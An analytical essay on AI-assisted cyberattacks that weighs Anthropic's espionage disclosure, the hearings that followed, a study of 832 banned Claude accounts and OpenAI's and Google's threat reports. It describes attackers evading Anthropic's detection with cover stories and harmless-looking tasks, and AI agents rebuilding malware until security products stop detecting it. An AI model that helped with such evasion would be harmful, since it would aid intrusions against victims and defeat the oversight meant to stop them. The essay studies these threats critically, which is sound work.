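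China rejected the accusation the day after Anthropic made it. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that the accusation was groundless and lacked evidence, and that China opposes hacking. Lin denied the claim but did not refute it, although the headline of The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, says that China did. His complaint about evidence is still partly fair, for the same reason that Beaumont's is.

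### Congress

On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. In its letter, the committee commended the company for disclosing the campaign, as CyberScoop reported. The committee presented the case as proof of what a well-resourced state could do with commercial American AI, even when the provider had strong safeguards. It relied on Anthropic's report and press coverage for the facts, so the letter isn't separate evidence that the campaign happened as described.

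The hackers misused Anthropic's product to attack others, but the House Homeland Security Committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), wrongly says that they attacked "the U.S. company", meaning Anthropic. The release also quotes the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, who had told Bloomberg that human defenders alone could not stop such attacks and that the United States should use AI in its defences.

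Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified on 17 December in Amodei's place. His testimony, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), explains how Anthropic noticed the campaign, a detail the New York Times had pointed out was missing. One of the company's automated detection systems raised an alert, and people then investigated. Graham said this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity.

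Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, asked why detecting the campaign had taken so long. Graham blamed the group's hidden network, harmless-looking tasks and cover story. Magaziner replied that a request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Defenders make such requests too, which is the dual-use problem that Klein and Moix had described in August.

Graham asked Congress to give the government's testing of AI models a permanent basis in law, to create better channels for sharing threat intelligence and to keep advanced chips from China. The existing channels do seem to need improvement. Anthropic had said it coordinated with the authorities, but when members asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security it dealt with, and what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, he couldn't tell them.

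Members of both parties took the case seriously, and often used it to support positions on other matters. Magaziner and his fellow Democrat Shri Thanedar attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Thanedar also wanted a ten-year extension of a 2015 law, due to expire in January, that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised the loss of hundreds of CISA employees. The Republican Josh Brecheen warned that attackers would find other ways to get the technology even if American companies improved their safeguards.

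Some of them also went beyond the evidence. Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against U.S. organizations", and the Republican Andy Ogles called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. In a written statement, Graham described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic has not said so, or said whether any of the successful break-ins were in the United States.

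### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics thought Anthropic had a political purpose. The Decoder reported that after Senator Chris Murphy responded to the findings by calling for tougher AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company.

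The White House adviser David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" in October, before the espionage report, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei also rejected the charge. Both men responded before the espionage report came out, so their answers don't address LeCun's complaint about it.

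Graham's testimony is a better guide to what Anthropic wanted from the case. He recommended transparency rules for the largest AI developers, which Anthropic had already proposed in July, and chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, but he did not ask Congress to restrict open models. So the company used the case to argue for policies it already favoured and that could help its business. This gives it a reason to make the campaign sound as autonomous as possible, and stretching 80–90% of tactical work to 80–90% of the campaign is the kind of exaggeration one would expect. It is a much weaker reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign, because the campaign showed its own product breaking into government agencies. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models.

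Congress has since begun examining open models, though only Chinese ones and mostly for other reasons. In April 2026, House chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar opened an inquiry into American companies' use of models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their main complaint is that Chinese companies copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, then release cheaper versions without the safeguards. The announcement mentions Anthropic's espionage report only as the reason for the December hearing.

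## Whether AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime

In the abstract that SANS published for his April 2026 keynote, Klein claims that AI now lets low-skilled operators clear "technical bars they couldn't before" and lets small teams work at a level once expected of state-backed groups. Either claim could be true without the other. The first would mean that more people can carry out serious attacks, and the second that people who were already capable can reach more victims.

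The 2025 cases mostly support the second claim, because the people behind GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 appear to have been already skilled. The ransomware seller, the North Korean workers and the novice in the March 2025 report fit the first claim better, but nobody knows what they could have done without Claude.

According to SiliconANGLE, Klein told the SANS summit that in the Chinese espionage campaign the human had "become the supervisor". Supervising takes knowledge, and a beginner would have been slower to notice Claude's false findings and less sure what to try next. As long as models make such mistakes, AI will probably help experts more than beginners with this kind of work.

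### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues looked beyond single cases by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned others in the same period, but the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to map onto the ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

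They also gave each actor a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can help with the requested harm, and the risk of the interface, with Claude Code and the programming interface scoring highest |
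| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Security risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that the score flags cases such as working malware with no known victim. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, despite the word "enablement" in its name. An expert with clear criminal intent gets more points than a beginner for the same help from Claude, although the beginner may have gained more from it.

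Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) sought help developing malware, and 64.7% used Claude to disguise code or files. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which was the best marker of a high-risk actor of any technique. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Over the year, use shifted slightly towards work inside networks. For example, searches for user accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

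The share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. This change struck the researchers most, and they took it as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily.

### Why the scores rose

Attackers' requests changed much less than their risk scores did. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed nearly the same. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose by 22.6 percentage points, and lateral movement alone can't explain that rise. Even if all 54 cases of lateral movement fell in the second half, they would make up only 13% of that half's accounts, assuming the accounts divided evenly between the two halves.

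A moderate change in the underlying scores can also produce a large jump in a category's share. If the scores followed a bell curve, an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. The average score in each half of the year would show how much riskier the actors became, but Guru and colleagues report only the average for the whole year.

The study acknowledges that better detection "may have contributed" to the rise, and it could have contributed a lot. The second half of the study began around when Anthropic was building new detection in response to GTG-2002, so the team may have become better at finding the highest-scoring kind of account just as such accounts became a larger share of its sample. Newer models could also have raised the scores, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do. In that case, AI was giving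 attackers more help, but the attackers themselves need not have changed.

The researchers also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. They give no count for either half, and a sample chosen for its detail couldn't show growth in the whole population anyway.

### Skill and risk

The study's main evidence for Klein's first claim is that skill had little to do with risk. When the researchers removed technical skill from the risk score, skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do the difficult work inside a compromised network for less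 sophisticated actors.

If AI had closed the gap between beginners and experts, one would expect a weak correlation, but a weak correlation could easily have other causes. Claude graded each actor's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which can be misleading, since an expert may type a short, careless instruction and a beginner may run an expert-level tool that Claude has just written. Guru and colleagues do not report checking these grades against human judgement, and random errors in them would push the correlation towards zero.

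The choice of accounts could also make skill look less important than it is. A beginner who does nothing alarming is unlikely to attract an investigation detailed enough for the study, and a highly skilled actor may never be caught. One of the study's results may be a sign of this bias. Actors who used only the chat interface scored about as high as those who used only Claude Code, although the formula gives Claude Code more points. Unless the interface counts for very little, the chat users must have scored higher on other parts of the formula, perhaps because Anthropic investigated them closely only when they did something worse.

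The reports also have no comparison group of attackers working without AI. Criminals could buy ready-made tools long before Claude existed, so attackers' skill may never have been closely related to the risk they posed.

Anthropic may already have better evidence. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skilled actors used models in live operations in the second half of the year, but they don't say how many. Counting the 54 lateral movement accounts by skill and half-year would give direct evidence on the claim, though it would show what beginners attempted rather than what they achieved. Help Net Security's headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, therefore goes further than the data.

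### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report made the first claim more strongly: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It said the method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of actor Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One reason is that anyone can now download attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the scaffolding. This matters if Klein was right that building the framework was the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. But selected cases can't show how many attackers use the method.

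The activity of the Russian-linked group GTG-20006 is strong evidence for the second claim. Anthropic considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the software of a drone vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

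When defenders detect an attacker's tool, someone normally has to spend time rewriting it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can produce them. The words "in theory" are needed because Anthropic doesn't say how long a rebuild took. The case has some outside support, since Anthropic says Microsoft had described in July how the group reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi.

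The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50014, worked for money. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic writes that the operators often may not have understood the systems they were in and left the details to the AI. That is closer to the first claim than anything in the espionage cases. Still, one affiliate ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials left in the code, which would take more than a beginner's skill to design, unless Claude designed it.

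Anthropic knows more about the skills of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a school of computing and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group had AI agents search for unknown flaws in network and security products around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The case suggests that AI can help well-trained students do work that normally requires experienced specialists, but it doesn't show that AI can do the same for novices.

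The most likely amateur in Anthropic's reports is GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist. This person tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14, using a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress against some of them. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't say what this person could do before using Claude.

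Anthropic itself cautions that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. It adds that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

Unlike the report on GTG-1002, the September report includes indicators of compromise for several operations, so outsiders have something to check.

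The press mostly repeated Anthropic's findings. Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, attributed them to the company and noted growing pressure for regulation. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, accepted outright the argument that AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime, writing that AI was "tearing down barriers" and that a handful of people could now do what once took legions. Basu took the examples from Anthropic's report, so they aren't independent evidence.

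### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has been more reserved. In October 2025, it expected more attackers to use AI to write malicious code but saw no evidence that its models were giving them novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes attackers adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". GTG-1002, which Anthropic disclosed the following month, had built a new workflow around Claude.

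By February 2026, OpenAI still found that attackers typically combined AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026). The case studies in the accompanying report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mainly cover scams and covert influence campaigns, so they offer little evidence on hacking.

The two companies disagree less than it seems. Anthropic also writes that no operation in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. It argues that attacks now take less labor because AI does the scouting, tool-building and sorting of stolen data that used to require a team. Novelty is a poor test of whether the barrier has fallen, because AI can let a beginner carry out a technique that experts have used for twenty years.

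### Google's reports

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has evidence that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has. It draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models, its own tracking of attackers, and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. This lets it find attacks that used another company's AI, though it often has to infer the AI's use from what the attackers left behind.

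The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives the example of criminals who planned a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model, probably not Gemini, had helped them discover the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular system administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

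The evidence that AI wrote the code is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score, which suggest that a model wrote it. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google argues that AI probably helped find the flaw because it was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners often miss. A careful human reader can also spot such mistakes. Google describes the criminals as prominent, so the case fits the claim about skilled attackers better than the one about beginners.

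Google broadly agrees with Anthropic about beginners. It writes that AI lowers the barrier to complex operations, but also finds that attackers mostly use AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

Google's assessments have moved towards Anthropic's over the past year. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how AI had made attackers more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. In September, according to CyberInsider, Google reported that one financially motivated actor had used several AI agents to build and launch a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's research still described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

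At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on defending against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks. This supports Anthropic's claim that such frameworks are spreading. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google has a commercial interest in its warning, as Anthropic does in its own. The company's announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also promotes a Gemini-based security product.

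The main counterargument comes from Mandiant, which did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. This counters the idea that AI has made old defences pointless, but it doesn't refute the argument that AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime, because AI may let more people find and exploit those same failures. Attackers in many of Anthropic's September cases also got in through stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing.

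### Comparing the three companies

| Company | What it can see | What it publishes | How it judges AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts and tool use on Claude | Detailed cases, a study of 832 accounts and, in September 2026, indicators for several operations | Speed, scale and depth compared with working without AI, plus a risk score |
| OpenAI | Use of its own models, and some related activity elsewhere | Case studies, in February 2026 mainly of scams and influence campaigns | Whether attackers gain new abilities, and how AI fits into their existing work |
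| Google | Use of Gemini, break-ins that Mandiant investigates and attackers it tracks | Regular surveys of many groups, including some that use other companies' models | Descriptive judgements, such as productivity gains |

All three companies say AI makes existing kinds of attack faster or easier. Their agreement is fairly good support for the claim about skilled attackers, since Google bases its conclusion partly on evidence from victims' networks. None of the companies has compared beginners with and without AI.

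That comparison is harder to draw from any one company's records because attackers combine models. OpenAI found in February that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, and a French-speaking hacktivist described by Anthropic used several models to check findings. Someone who learned a technique from ChatGPT and then had Claude carry it out could appear, in Claude's logs, to have already known it.
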